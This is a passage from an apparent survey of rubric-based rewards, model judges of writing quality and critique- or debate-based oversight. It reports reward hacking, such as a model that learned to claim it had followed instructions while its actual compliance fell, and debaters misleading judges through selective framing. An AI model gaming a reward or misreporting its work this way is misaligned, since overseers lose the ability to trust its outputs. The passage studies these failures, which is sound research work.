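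But the experiment doesn't measure precision or recall. A critic could earn a high reward by naming a weakness that the writer can easily fix while ignoring a worse one that the writer can't. What counts as a real weakness also depends on the judge model. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score a sample again, it chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the drafts, but the two models may share some tastes. If both score slow openings lower, the critic will learn to criticize them because its reward will rise when the writer speeds them up.

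## Can a judgment of taste be turned into checkable criteria?

A judge model that scores fast openings higher can pass that taste on to a critic without anyone having written it down. A rubric puts the standard in writing as a list of criteria. This works well for criteria that code or a careful reader can confirm, but only partly for a word like "engaging". A developer can break "engaging" into more specific criteria, but many of these are still judgment calls, and someone chooses which ones to list according to their own taste.

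### How a rubric produces a reward

In the usual version, a judge gives each criterion a result from 0 to 1, and the text's score is a weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × result) / sum of weights.

This score can replace a reward model's score in training. For example, an invented rubric for an essay that argues for a new footbridge has five checkable items with a weight of 1 each: the essay has a title, stays under 800 words, names two sources, states the cost and ends with a recommendation. A sixth item, "the essay is engaging", has a weight of 2, so the weights add up to 7. Essay A meets all five checkable items but is dull, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71. Essay B is engaging and meets every checkable item except stating the cost, so it scores 6/7, or 0.86.

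If the developer removes the "engaging" criterion because nobody can check it, A scores 5/5 and B scores 4/5. The ranking reverses, and training now favours complete but dull essays.

Keeping the item also has drawbacks. B wins whenever "engaging" weighs more than the item B missed, so someone has to decide how many checkable items a lively essay is worth. The outcome also depends heavily on the judge. Some rubrics allow half marks, and a judge who found A half engaging would raise its score to 6/7, level with B, because half a mark on the vaguest item would count as much as stating the cost.

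### Code, model judges and hard rules

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a checking method for each criterion. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a multiple-choice letter, a language model copies the value from the response and code compares it with the right answer. The model doesn't see the right answer, so it can't substitute it for a wrong one. For all other criteria, a language model judges the response and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. In the footbridge example, code could compare the stated cost with the true one, but a model would have to judge whether the essay is engaging.

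The researchers also rule out having a model answer "true" or "false" to a complicated question and then using code to confirm that the answer was "true". This would make the criterion look more checkable than it is, because the code would only be checking the model's opinion. The same problem would arise if the model were asked whether a piece of writing is "engaging". In tests on questions about images, not writing, the method raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training that checked each task only as a whole.

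A criterion's importance doesn't determine how a judge checks it. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, present ReVeR, a system that divides criteria into hard rules and principles. A hard rule is an explicit requirement that a response either meets or fails, while a principle is a quality scored from 0 to 100. The judge decides separately whether to run a program or rely on reading. "Don't reveal the ending" would be a hard rule for a book review, but someone has to read the review to apply it. A preference for short sentences could be a principle, even though a program can measure sentence length.

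An example from the ReVeR paper shows why running a program helps. A user asked which college to choose and required the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and preferred the first answer in all six runs. A judge from another system had the same rule but could only read the answers, and it preferred the second in all six comparisons. Both answers asked about the user's preferences instead of recommending a college, and counting letters can't settle whether that was sensible, which is a matter of judgment.

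ReVeR counts the hard rules a response meets, then adds the response's average principle score divided by 101. The second part is always less than 1, so it only affects the ranking of responses that meet the same number of hard rules. Yu and colleagues instead mark each criterion as essential or additional, and a response that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The table shows how both methods score the two essays.

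| How the results combine | Essay A (complete, dull) | Essay B (no cost, engaging) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all six items | 0.71 | 0.86 | B |
| Weighted average, with A half engaging | 0.86 | 0.86 | Tie |
| Weighted average without "engaging" | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Liu and Wang: five hard rules, with engagement at 20 for A and 90 for B | 5.20 | 4.89 | A |
| Yu and colleagues: five essential items, "engaging" additional | 0.71 | 0 | A |

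None of these rules is more objective than the others. A council approving a budget would want the essay that includes the cost, while a newspaper might prefer the one people will finish. Putting checkable items first makes the reward more predictable, but it also means deciding that a missing title matters more than any amount of dullness.

### Replacing a vague word

Aich and colleagues treat a word such as "clear", "professional" or "engaging" as a fault in a rubric only if it has no anchor, such as a list of required elements, a measurable threshold, or examples of what does and doesn't qualify. A decision rule can also serve as an anchor, such as counting an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. Their sample rubric for a professional email declining a meeting gives two points for declining and proposing another time, two for a greeting and a sign-off, and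 one for avoiding negative or insulting language. They contrast this with a rubric that gives ten points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed", which leaves the grader to decide what those words mean.

Two graders would probably give the email the same score, but they would be grading something narrower than professionalism, since an email could earn all five points and still sound curt. In the footbridge rubric, "engaging" might become "opens with a specific person, event or question", which any reader can check. But a dull opening about a clerk filing a form would pass, and a startling general claim would fail. The anchor makes graders more consistent because the developer uses taste to choose the anchor, not to grade each essay.

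Another approach is to split a broad criterion into several narrower ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that careless criteria can be worse than none. Without a rubric, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, picked the better of two answers in 55.6% of pairs on the JudgeBench benchmark. With rubrics it had written from the requests alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%.

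Their remedy starts with eight sample answers to the request. If more than two of them satisfy a criterion, a model splits it into finer ones, because a criterion that many answers meet does little to separate them. The system then discards criteria that duplicate others or favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and gives less weight to criteria whose results tend to rise and fall together. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3% on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Accuracy also rose on human preferences between chatbot answers, from 67.1% to 73.7%.

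Reducing the weight of overlapping criteria matters for taste because it is easy to write several criteria that mean nearly the same thing. If the footbridge rubric replaced "engaging" with "lively", "vivid" and "holds the reader's attention", each with a weight of 2, B would beat A by 0.91 to 0.45, even though all three describe much the same quality. The filter based on weaker and stronger models is harder to defend for writing. A stronger model usually reasons better, but a weaker one may write the livelier opening, and the filter could then discard a criterion that rewards liveliness.

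Liu and Wang found that training a model to write rubrics that predict people's preferences can make its criteria vaguer. They first trained the model to imitate rubrics that a stronger model had written from the request alone. They then rewarded it whenever its rubric led a judge to pick the answer people had preferred. On requests with explicit instructions, the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53%, and the F1 score for matching expert-written rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1. Generic qualities such as accuracy replaced requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

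The judge's accuracy on the same requests hardly changed, going from 61.0% to 62.1%. Ties earned no reward, and scores out of 100 break ties that pass-or-fail rules leave. A rubric can therefore predict preferences about as well as before while describing what the user asked for less accurately.

### Measured gains in writing

Much of the early evidence for rubric rewards comes from outside creative writing. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions. Their best method improved results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by up to 31% relative to training on a single overall score from a model judge. Medical answers can be open-ended, but many of the criteria concern facts and safety, so the result provides little evidence about whether rubric rewards would work for tone or suspense.

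In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each request before any model had answered it. During training, another model marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and the weighted average of these marks was the rubric score. The full reward also included an overall mark out of 10 and code checks for requirements such as word counts. All four models trained this way improved on two writing benchmarks, by 3 to 20 points on Creative Writing v3 and by 5 to 9 points on WritingBench.

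For one of the four, a small model, they also compared several rewards under the same conditions.

| Reward used in training | WritingBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.4 |
| Overall mark only | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 58.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 58.7 |
| Rubric, overall mark and code | 59.3 |

The rubric was clearly better than a bare overall mark. But an ordinary reward model, which has no written criteria, did slightly better than the rubric alone and almost as well as the full combination. Scores varied by about half a point between evaluation runs, so the last three rows are nearly tied. Written criteria helped most on a test of explicit instructions, where a program could check the result. The model trained with the full reward followed 69.2% of requests exactly, compared with 56.1% after training with the ordinary reward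 model.

GPT-4.1 scored both writing benchmarks, so the gains partly reflect the kind of writing it rates highly. Weng and colleagues also showed three people 150 pairs of responses, two thirds of them to writing prompts. The majority preferred the trained model's response in 51% of pairs and the original model's in 9%, and called the rest ties. These readers weren't experts, and they compared the trained model only with the original. Their judgments support the claim that training improved the text, but don't show that a rubric improves it more than an ordinary reward model would.

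### Gaming the checklist

Critics of rubrics object that a checklist rewards the presence of things that usually accompany good writing. In one of Aich and colleagues' examples, a recommendation earns full marks if it lists at least ten advantages and ten disadvantages, even if they are irrelevant or repetitive. A person using the rubric might notice the padding and mark it down anyway, but training removes that safeguard. Yu and colleagues point out that a scoring mistake that merely adds noise to an evaluation becomes an incentive once a model trains on the score.

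Liu and Wang observed this when they trained a model with a rubric-based reward from another system, Rubric-ARM. On a test of explicit instructions, 56 of the model's 541 responses included a claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. The share of requests it followed exactly fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. On a separate benchmark where a model judges chatbot answers, its score rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after a correction for style.

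This is good evidence that a model can exploit a judge that only reads, but it doesn't show that every rubric leads models to do so. Training on another system's rubric reward produced only one such statement, and training on ReVeR's produced at most two. ReVeR's judge can also count the words itself, so falsely claiming to have kept within a word limit doesn't affect the result. No program can check matters of taste in the same way, so if an essay says it will grip the reader from the first line, a judge still has to decide whether it does.

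Defenders of rubrics reply that criteria can test how the parts of a text work together. Weng and colleagues instruct their rubric writer that, for creative work, at least half the criteria should do more than check that something is present. "Has dialogue" and "has an ending" are poor criteria because any model can add a line of dialogue or stop. Better criteria require that a conflict have a cause, a response and later consequences, or that characters' relationships change after a key event. These are harder to fake because a model would have to change the story in several places to meet them.

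The reply is reasonable, but these criteria still require judgment. Two readers can agree that a quarrel happens on page one and still disagree about whether it caused the silence on page three. The instructions also reflect a taste in endings, favouring those that pick up earlier threads over those that stop abruptly, although some writers stop abruptly on purpose. Weng and colleagues didn't compare their rubrics with simple checklists, so their results don't show whether criteria about structure caused the gains or made the reward harder to game.

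### Criteria that one model can pass to another

All these methods assume that words can convey a standard to whoever applies it. Spangher and colleagues tested how far this holds between language models in the experiment where a second model infers a criterion from a first model's labels. A model then applies the inferred and original criteria to new texts, and the researchers measure how closely the two sets of labels match. The 1,270 original criteria came from areas such as humour, creative writing, news and peer review.

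They paired 14 models of different sizes and improved the wording of each criterion before testing it. For comparison, they included simple rules that code can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They then fitted a curve to show how recovery changed with model capability.

| Result | Criteria | What was typical of them |
|---|---|---|
| Already transmitted about as well as the simple rules | 321 | Local patterns, such as a set-up followed by a punchline |
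| Still improving with more capable models | 884 | Structure across a whole text, such as consistent rules in an invented world, and complex checkable features |
| Levelled off below the simple rules | 65 | Awareness of identities and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes |

Only 5% of the criteria levelled off, which is encouraging for people who write rubrics. But the 884 criteria labelled "still improving" were classified by projecting a curve, and some may level off later. The boundaries between groups are also uncertain, since 163 criteria had less than a 60% chance of ending up in the same group when the researchers resampled the data.

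For the 65 criteria that levelled off, showing the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help, and neither did using GPT-5.6, a far more capable model than the original 14. Adding examples to the first model's instructions made almost no difference on average. This weakens the case for using examples to clarify a vague word, at least when both the grader and the writer are language models.

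The experiment measures how well a rule passes between models, and the researchers acknowledge that a wrong rule can pass as successfully as a correct one. Suppose a model asked to label engaging essays marks the longer ones instead. The second model could easily work out "longer than average" and reproduce the labels almost perfectly. "Engaging" would then appear to be a criterion that words convey well, although neither model had judged engagement.

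A criterion can fail between models without being a matter of taste. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 criteria that levelled off, and they report moderate or high agreement for 76% of these (28 of 37). Annotators agreed well about whom a dark-humour meme was mocking (kappa 0.72) and whether a television scene was a parody (Krippendorff's alpha 0.82), but poorly about whether a joke's premise was original (kappa 0.19).

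Human studies existed for 679 of the criteria that models transmitted well or increasingly well, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. For example, people agreed little on how funny a joke is (alpha = 0.12). The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts and kinds of raters, but it doesn't support the idea that criteria are more objective if models can pass them on easily. Two models may share a definition of "funny" that differs from those of human audiences.

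### Recognising a flaw without stating it

A model may also respond to a flaw that it doesn't put into words. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at writing critiques that exposed the flaw. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express as critiques.

A less generous explanation for some of this gap is that a model can use cues such as a summary's length to predict that readers will dislike it, without finding a specific flaw to report in a critique. Under either explanation, a developer who asks a model what makes an essay engaging will get a list of the qualities it can name, but its preferences between essays may depend on qualities it doesn't list.

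An overall mark can reflect qualities that nobody has listed. Weng and colleagues found signs of this when they used their scores to pick the best of several responses on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall mark alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. The benchmark includes mathematics, safety and factual questions, so the improvement doesn't come from taste alone. But the improvement does suggest that separate criteria and a general impression each measure something the other doesn't.

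A rubric is more useful than an unexplained score to a person supervising the model. If the footbridge essay loses points on a rubric for not stating the bridge's cost, the person can check whether the essay states it. When a model gives the essay 6 out of 10 without a reason, the person has to either trust the number or read the essay and form their own opinion.

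## How well do models judge writing once the plain errors are removed?

The reliability of such a number depends on how often models prefer the writing that people prefer. Many tests overstate this agreement, because a judge can often pick the better of two texts by noticing a wrong date or an ignored instruction. When researchers remove most errors of that kind, accuracy ranges from no better than chance to about 80%. Accuracy depends largely on whose preferences the model has to match and whether it has trained on similar ones.

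### WritingPreferenceBench

The most direct attempt to remove the errors is WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts described in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two creative-writing teachers outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and a language model expanded the outlines into full requests. Twenty models then each wrote five responses to every request. An automatic screen discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request.

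Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and publishable). The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different. They then tested 21 models in both languages, with 50% as the score expected from guessing.

| Kind of judge | Models | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest score |
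|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models, which give only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8%, 62.6% |
| General language models, asked to choose | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0%, 68.7% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3%, 81.8% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that preference training mainly teaches models to detect objective errors, and that judging style may require written reasoning. The second conclusion rests largely on one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, whose English score of 81.8% is the paper's headline figure for reasoning reward models. (The 64.6% in the table is the average of all six published scores for reasoning reward models, three in each language.) The other two reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, no better than the best ordinary reward model's 62.6%. Reasoning gave the general language models no consistent advantage either.

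An average near 50% can come from combining models that tend to pick the texts annotators preferred with models that tend to pick the others, even if few of them choose at random. On 1,200 pairs, random guesses would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, so the ordinary reward model's choices, at 62.6%, clearly match the annotators' preferences to some extent. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, which is too low for guessing, and seems to have leaned towards the texts that annotators liked less.

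One row of the results is probably a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B come from different developers and differ greatly in size, yet their English scores are identical in seven of eight genres and one point apart in the eighth. This hardly affects the main average for ordinary reward models, which would rise only to about 54.7% even if one of the two had scored 62.6%. But the researchers also claim that larger reward models do no better than smaller ones, and in English that claim depends on the Skywork row.

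The paper also stresses that accuracy varies widely by genre, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes appear in Chinese poetry, where almost every score is a multiple of one eleventh. There were probably only 11 pairs of poems, so the lowest-scoring model got two right and the highest-scoring model got nine.

The screening also left some plain differences between the texts. The annotators' instructions covered grammar, accuracy and following the request as well as creativity, and a score of 1 could mean awkward wording or even the wrong language. The median rejected Chinese text scored 1. Chosen English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. The chosen texts also varied about three times as much in length. A judge that always picked the longer text might therefore beat chance, and its score would be a useful baseline.

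Ying and colleagues compare their results with scores of about 95% on another benchmark, but its texts differ in many ways besides the errors. To show that models rely on errors, researchers would need to test them on the same pairs with and without errors.

The agreement rule also narrows what the benchmark measures. If one annotator loves a slow opening and another hates it, their scores tend to cancel out and the pair is likely to drop out of the set. The surviving pairs mostly reflect shared taste, not the differences that Hume thought innocent. Some pairs also survive by chance. If readers in general split evenly over two texts, three readers picked at random will still all prefer the same one a quarter of the time, and the "right" answer then depends on which three the researchers asked.

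### Newer judges on the same pairs

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested more recent models on 263 of these pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Some judges often chose whichever text was in a particular position. When a judge does this, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on the pair. The last column uses this fact to calculate each judge's accuracy on the pairs where it chose the same text both times.

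| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where the order changed the choice | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |

Each accuracy figure could be off by about six points because the sample is small, so the exact ranking means little. But the judges seem to fail in different ways. Kimi-K2.6 almost always stuck to its choice, and that choice matched the annotators' only slightly more than half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched them fairly well when it stuck to its choice, but it did so for only 38% of the pairs.

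Giving the judges a rubric made almost no difference on average (57.7% without, 57.8% with). A reference answer raised average accuracy from 55% to 82% when the task was to check whether a final answer was correct, but nobody could supply a suitable reference for the creative writing.

The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these judges and may do better. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5, a later model, compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. This result is more encouraging, but it comes from only ten pairs, and nobody had removed the plain errors from the reports.

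### Reddit voters and professional writers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes by ordinary readers to compare pairs of stories written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum. The story with more votes counts as the better one. To make the votes more meaningful, the researchers used only pairs in which the vote counts differed by at least 25% and the winner was posted later, so that it had less time to collect votes. Winners were longer in 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side.

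On the 2,480 test pairs, the best general language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time. Models trained on about 44,000 similar pairs reached 78%. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that bad grammar or incoherence seldom explained why a story lost, while winners often had a twist or a good joke. So models can predict much of a community's taste when they have seen its past choices.

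Training a model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, the opposite of what *Beyond Correctness* would suggest. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on varied preferences, also found that on writing, a model that generates text to reach its verdict was less accurate (62.4%) than one that gives only a score (67.7%).

Much of what the trained models learn about Reddit votes is hard to write down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted votes in the same forum from up to 144 written criteria and programmed checks. The chance of scoring a popular story above a less popular one was 0.67 for the criteria and 0.79 for a model also trained on the stories. Correcting for cues unrelated to quality lowered the second figure by about 0.05. The criteria predicted editors' choices of the best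 stories as well as the trained model did, so a crowd's taste may be harder to describe than that of a few experts.

Professional writers provide a different standard. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five existing datasets into 4,729 comparisons. Four of the sets contain expert judgments, and the fifth contains votes by users of a chatbot site. They also trained a model on paragraphs from their earlier study, before and after professional writers edited them. The table includes an AI detector, which estimates only whether a text is AI-generated, and Fein and colleagues' results on the same sets with their Reddit-trained model.

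| Texts compared | GPT-4o | o3 | AI detector | Trained on Reddit votes | Trained on experts' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI writing | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100% | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| *New Yorker* and AI stories | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 72.6% |
| Award-winning authors and student imitators | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 66.8% | 67.3% |
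| Chatbot answers (users' votes) | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Average of the five | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 53.1% | 74.3% |

The averages favour any model that can recognise AI writing. The detector beat o3 even though it doesn't measure quality. GPT-4o, by contrast, preferred the AI text to the human one more than nine times in ten. Without the first row, the expert-trained model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four. The two were level on pairs of human texts, and the expert-trained model was close to chance on the chatbot users' votes.

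A model that learns one group's taste therefore may not predict another's. The Reddit-trained model did well only on the pairs of human texts. Even with ordinary readers, its advantage shrank on new material. Fein and colleagues had it pick the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowdworkers preferred the story it picked as best only 56.4% of the time.

Nine professional writers also tested the expert-trained model on new drafts and edits. They agreed with its preferences 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when its scores for two texts differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. When the scores were within half a point, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time. A developer could therefore ignore the model's preference when its scores are close.

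### Length, lists and jargon

Some disagreements between models and people come from superficial features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: extra length, a list format, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then had it rewrite each result without the feature, so both versions had been rewritten. For each feature, three people compared the two versions of 100 answers, and the researchers checked whether reward models preferred the same version as the majority.

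The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed more than half the time, and they also overvalued length. Models strongly preferred lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed only about 15% of the time. A model that strongly prefers a superficial feature is therefore not necessarily wrong about what readers want.

The training data partly explains the errors. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer slightly more often (54.4% of the time), though it may also have been better in other ways. A reward model can learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality and favour it even when nothing else differs.

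Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5% on average, with large improvements for jargon and vagueness. But for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training had discouraged a preference for lists that readers shared.

The questions in that study asked for information or opinions, so the figures may not apply to fiction. But long reports can mislead judges in a similar way. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. A model judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

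### What one score does when readers disagree

Even a reward model with none of these biases would have trouble with divided taste, because it gives each text a single score for all readers. Suppose a share p of readers prefer text A to text B. Under the preference formula, the rewards that best fit their choices satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 90% of readers prefer text A, its reward is 2.2 higher than text B's. If 60% do, it is 0.41 higher. If readers split evenly, both texts get the same reward. That would also happen if every reader thought the texts equally good and chose at random, so equal rewards don't show whether readers disagree or have no preference.

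A story could have a slow, fast or bland opening. If half the readers rank these, from best to worst, as slow, bland, fast, and the other half rank them as fast, bland, slow, each pair splits the readers evenly. All three openings then get the same reward, although the bland one is nobody's favourite, and a small bias towards length or jargon would be enough to decide which one training encourages. If 60% of readers preferred the slow opening, it would get the highest reward, and training would push the model towards the opening that the other 40% like least.

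Real voters may differ this much. *SlopBench* (2026) describes an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues, who ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 voters on a comparison site. The average correlation between a voter's ranking and the combined ranking was 0.04 with the preference formula and 0.43 with Elo, the rating method from chess. Such a large difference between methods suggests that the estimates for individual voters are unreliable, so the lower figure may exaggerate how much people disagree.

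### Predicting one reader's taste

The alternative is to predict what a particular reader or group will prefer. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to choose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs of literary passages, each about 150 words long. The readers agreed only minimally. A small model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and training on 15 choices was enough for about 70%. The same kind of model was only 67.7% accurate at predicting the majority's choice, about the same as a general language model with no data about the readers.

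The readers had also filled in a survey about their habits and favourite genres, but adding their answers didn't reliably improve the predictions. Information about the user seemed to help much more in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where reward models given no such information were right 70% to 75% of the time and a judge given the user's true criteria was right at least 97.8% of the time. But those criteria came from needs that users had stated, and they also defined which answer counted as better. For literary taste, developers would first have to find such criteria, and readers' descriptions of themselves appear to be a poor source.

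Predicting a group's taste requires less data from each person than predicting an individual's. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled how much weight each reader gave to various features of a text, then grouped the readers by those weights alone. This produced two clusters, one mostly general readers and the other mostly critics and experts, with literature students spread across both. A developer could train one reward model for each cluster and say whose preferences each score predicts. They could then test a claim such as "literary critics will probably like this less" by asking some critics.

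## Can oversight by critique work beyond code and mathematics?

A reward model can learn to predict which stories literary critics will dislike, but people who supervise models often have to judge harder questions, such as whether an argument is strong or a plan is wise. Optimists think critiques can help with these too, because on any subject a critique replaces a large judgment with a smaller one. Others are more cautious and think developers should use critic models to find checkable flaws and leave everything else to people. Sceptics argue that checking can't settle the most important questions about a text, so a critic model that catches every wrong date still leaves the supervisor with most of the problem.

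### Turning a large judgment into a small one

Suppose a county asks a model for a forty-page plan to replace its old bridges. The official who has to approve it must weigh everything in it. If a critic points out that the cost estimate leaves out road closures, the official can confirm this by reading one page. Whether the omission matters is a judgment call, but an engineer could help the official decide whether closures would make repair cheaper than replacement, which is a much narrower question than whether the plan is good.

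Experiments partly support the optimists. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critiques helped raters find planted flaws in summaries without much changing the time they took. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on code, but when it objected to answers that a rater had called "flawless", reviewers found a substantial problem in 24% of them. Most of the tasks in this test didn't involve code, so at least part of the skill seems to carry over. But these experiments mainly show that critics can point out flaws people have overlooked. They provide less evidence about how well critiques work when readers all notice a feature but weigh it differently.

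Some judgments also don't get easier when a critic breaks them into parts. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change, which may raise complex economic questions that may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. In the county's case, the cost of closures depends on future traffic, which depends on whether the local factory stays open, which may depend on the bridges.

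### Texts that nobody can criticise

Using critiques for training creates a further difficulty, because training then aims at texts about which nobody can make a valid complaint. In one measurement, Saunders and colleagues counted an answer as poor if a person judged any critique of it both valid and severe. A story may never pass this test, because readers with different preferences may each accept a complaint that the others reject, whereas a correct sum passes however many critics attack it. Even with summaries, raters found something to criticise in a little under 70% of the best models' outputs.

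The difficulty grows with the number of complaints. Suppose a critic's only complaints about a sound text are n quibbles, and a rater accepts each one independently with probability 0.1. The probability that the rater rejects them all, and the text passes, is 0.9ⁿ. Suppose a second text attracts the same quibbles but also has one real flaw, which the critic always reports, and the rater accepts that report 80% of the time.

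| Quibbles | Sound text survives | Flawed text survives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| 8 | 43% | 9% | 34 points |
| 20 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

The critic finds the real flaw in every row, but its result becomes less and less useful for telling which text has the flaw. Saunders and colleagues noticed a related effect, in which a critic can gain by trying out complaints it has little confidence in. They expected the effect to be small for capable models, because checking a complaint is much easier than finding one. That is reasonable for a wrong digit, but when the complaint is about tone, there may be nothing to check, and each attempt is another chance to persuade the rater.

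Weighting complaints by severity solves much of this problem. On the doubling scale these researchers used, a minor flaw might take off one point and a major flaw four. On average, a text would then lose two points to twenty quibbles, give or take about 1.3, and another 3.2 if it had a major flaw. The flawed text would usually stand out again. But this works only if raters agree on which flaws are minor, which is also a matter of judgment.

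The calculation also assumes that acceptances are independent. If one rater in ten accepts every quibble and the others accept none, the average acceptance rate is still 0.1, but a sound text passes 90% of the time however long the list of quibbles is. The model still learns to please that tenth of raters, because only they reject sound texts.

Saunders and colleagues reply that each rater can pick out the complaints that matter to them. This works well for a personal writing assistant, where a complaint only has to matter to one person and a developer could use that person's selections to adapt a model to them. The reply doesn't help with a county plan or an encyclopedia article, where one text has to serve everybody and someone must decide whose complaints count.

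They also suggest that critiques could reconcile raters who disagree, since some people may not know about a problem, such as a slur they don't recognise. This should work when the disagreement comes from missing information, but is less likely to work when both raters know the same facts and want different things.

### Arguments with too many steps

An argument can also be wrong even when no one can find the error. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after experiments on debate, a method in which two sides argue before a judge. Debate relies on the opponent being able to point out a false step in any argument for a false conclusion. But a debater can build a long argument from steps that all look plausible, so that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can identify the false one.

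Suppose the county's plan depends on 50 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all 50 are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the official should doubt the plan even after finding every claim convincing. Yet a critic who attacks any one claim will be wrong 98% of the time. The critic could object that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but the same objection would apply to a sound plan with 50 such claims. An official who accepted it would have to reject every long argument, including the sound ones, but ignoring it would mean approving many arguments that contain a false claim.

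Code is easier to check than a thirty-year bridge plan because a test can show that a program fails before anyone has located the bug, while no one can quickly test how the plan will turn out.

Later work on debate has changed the rules to make such arguments harder to exploit. In Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 protocol, one debater estimates the probability of a particular result at each step, and the opponent may stop the debate to dispute an estimate. The judge then examines only that step, if necessary by consulting human judgment many times and averaging the answers. In their 2025 version, prover-estimator debate, one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability, so an honest opponent can express doubt without finding the faulty step.

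The guarantees depend on a stability condition: roughly, small errors about individual steps must not change the conclusion. The 50-claim plan violates this condition because raising each claim's chance of being true from 98% to 99% would raise the chance that all 50 are true from 36% to 61%, and few people could tell 98% confidence from 99%. An argument with several independent reasons for the same conclusion would be more stable, so the protocols may suit some essays and reports better than others.

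Even a correct verdict leaves many of a debater's choices unsupervised. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In a summary, those choices are a large part of what people want to judge. For example, the bridge summary that blamed the lorries could mislead readers even if all its sentences were accurate.

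### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

Research proposals are a good test of the sceptics' view. A reader can check whether a proposal includes a comparison with existing methods, but whether the project deserves six months of work depends on its importance and chances of success. Judging proposals also matters in practice, because AI companies want models to do more safety research and someone has to decide which ideas to pursue.

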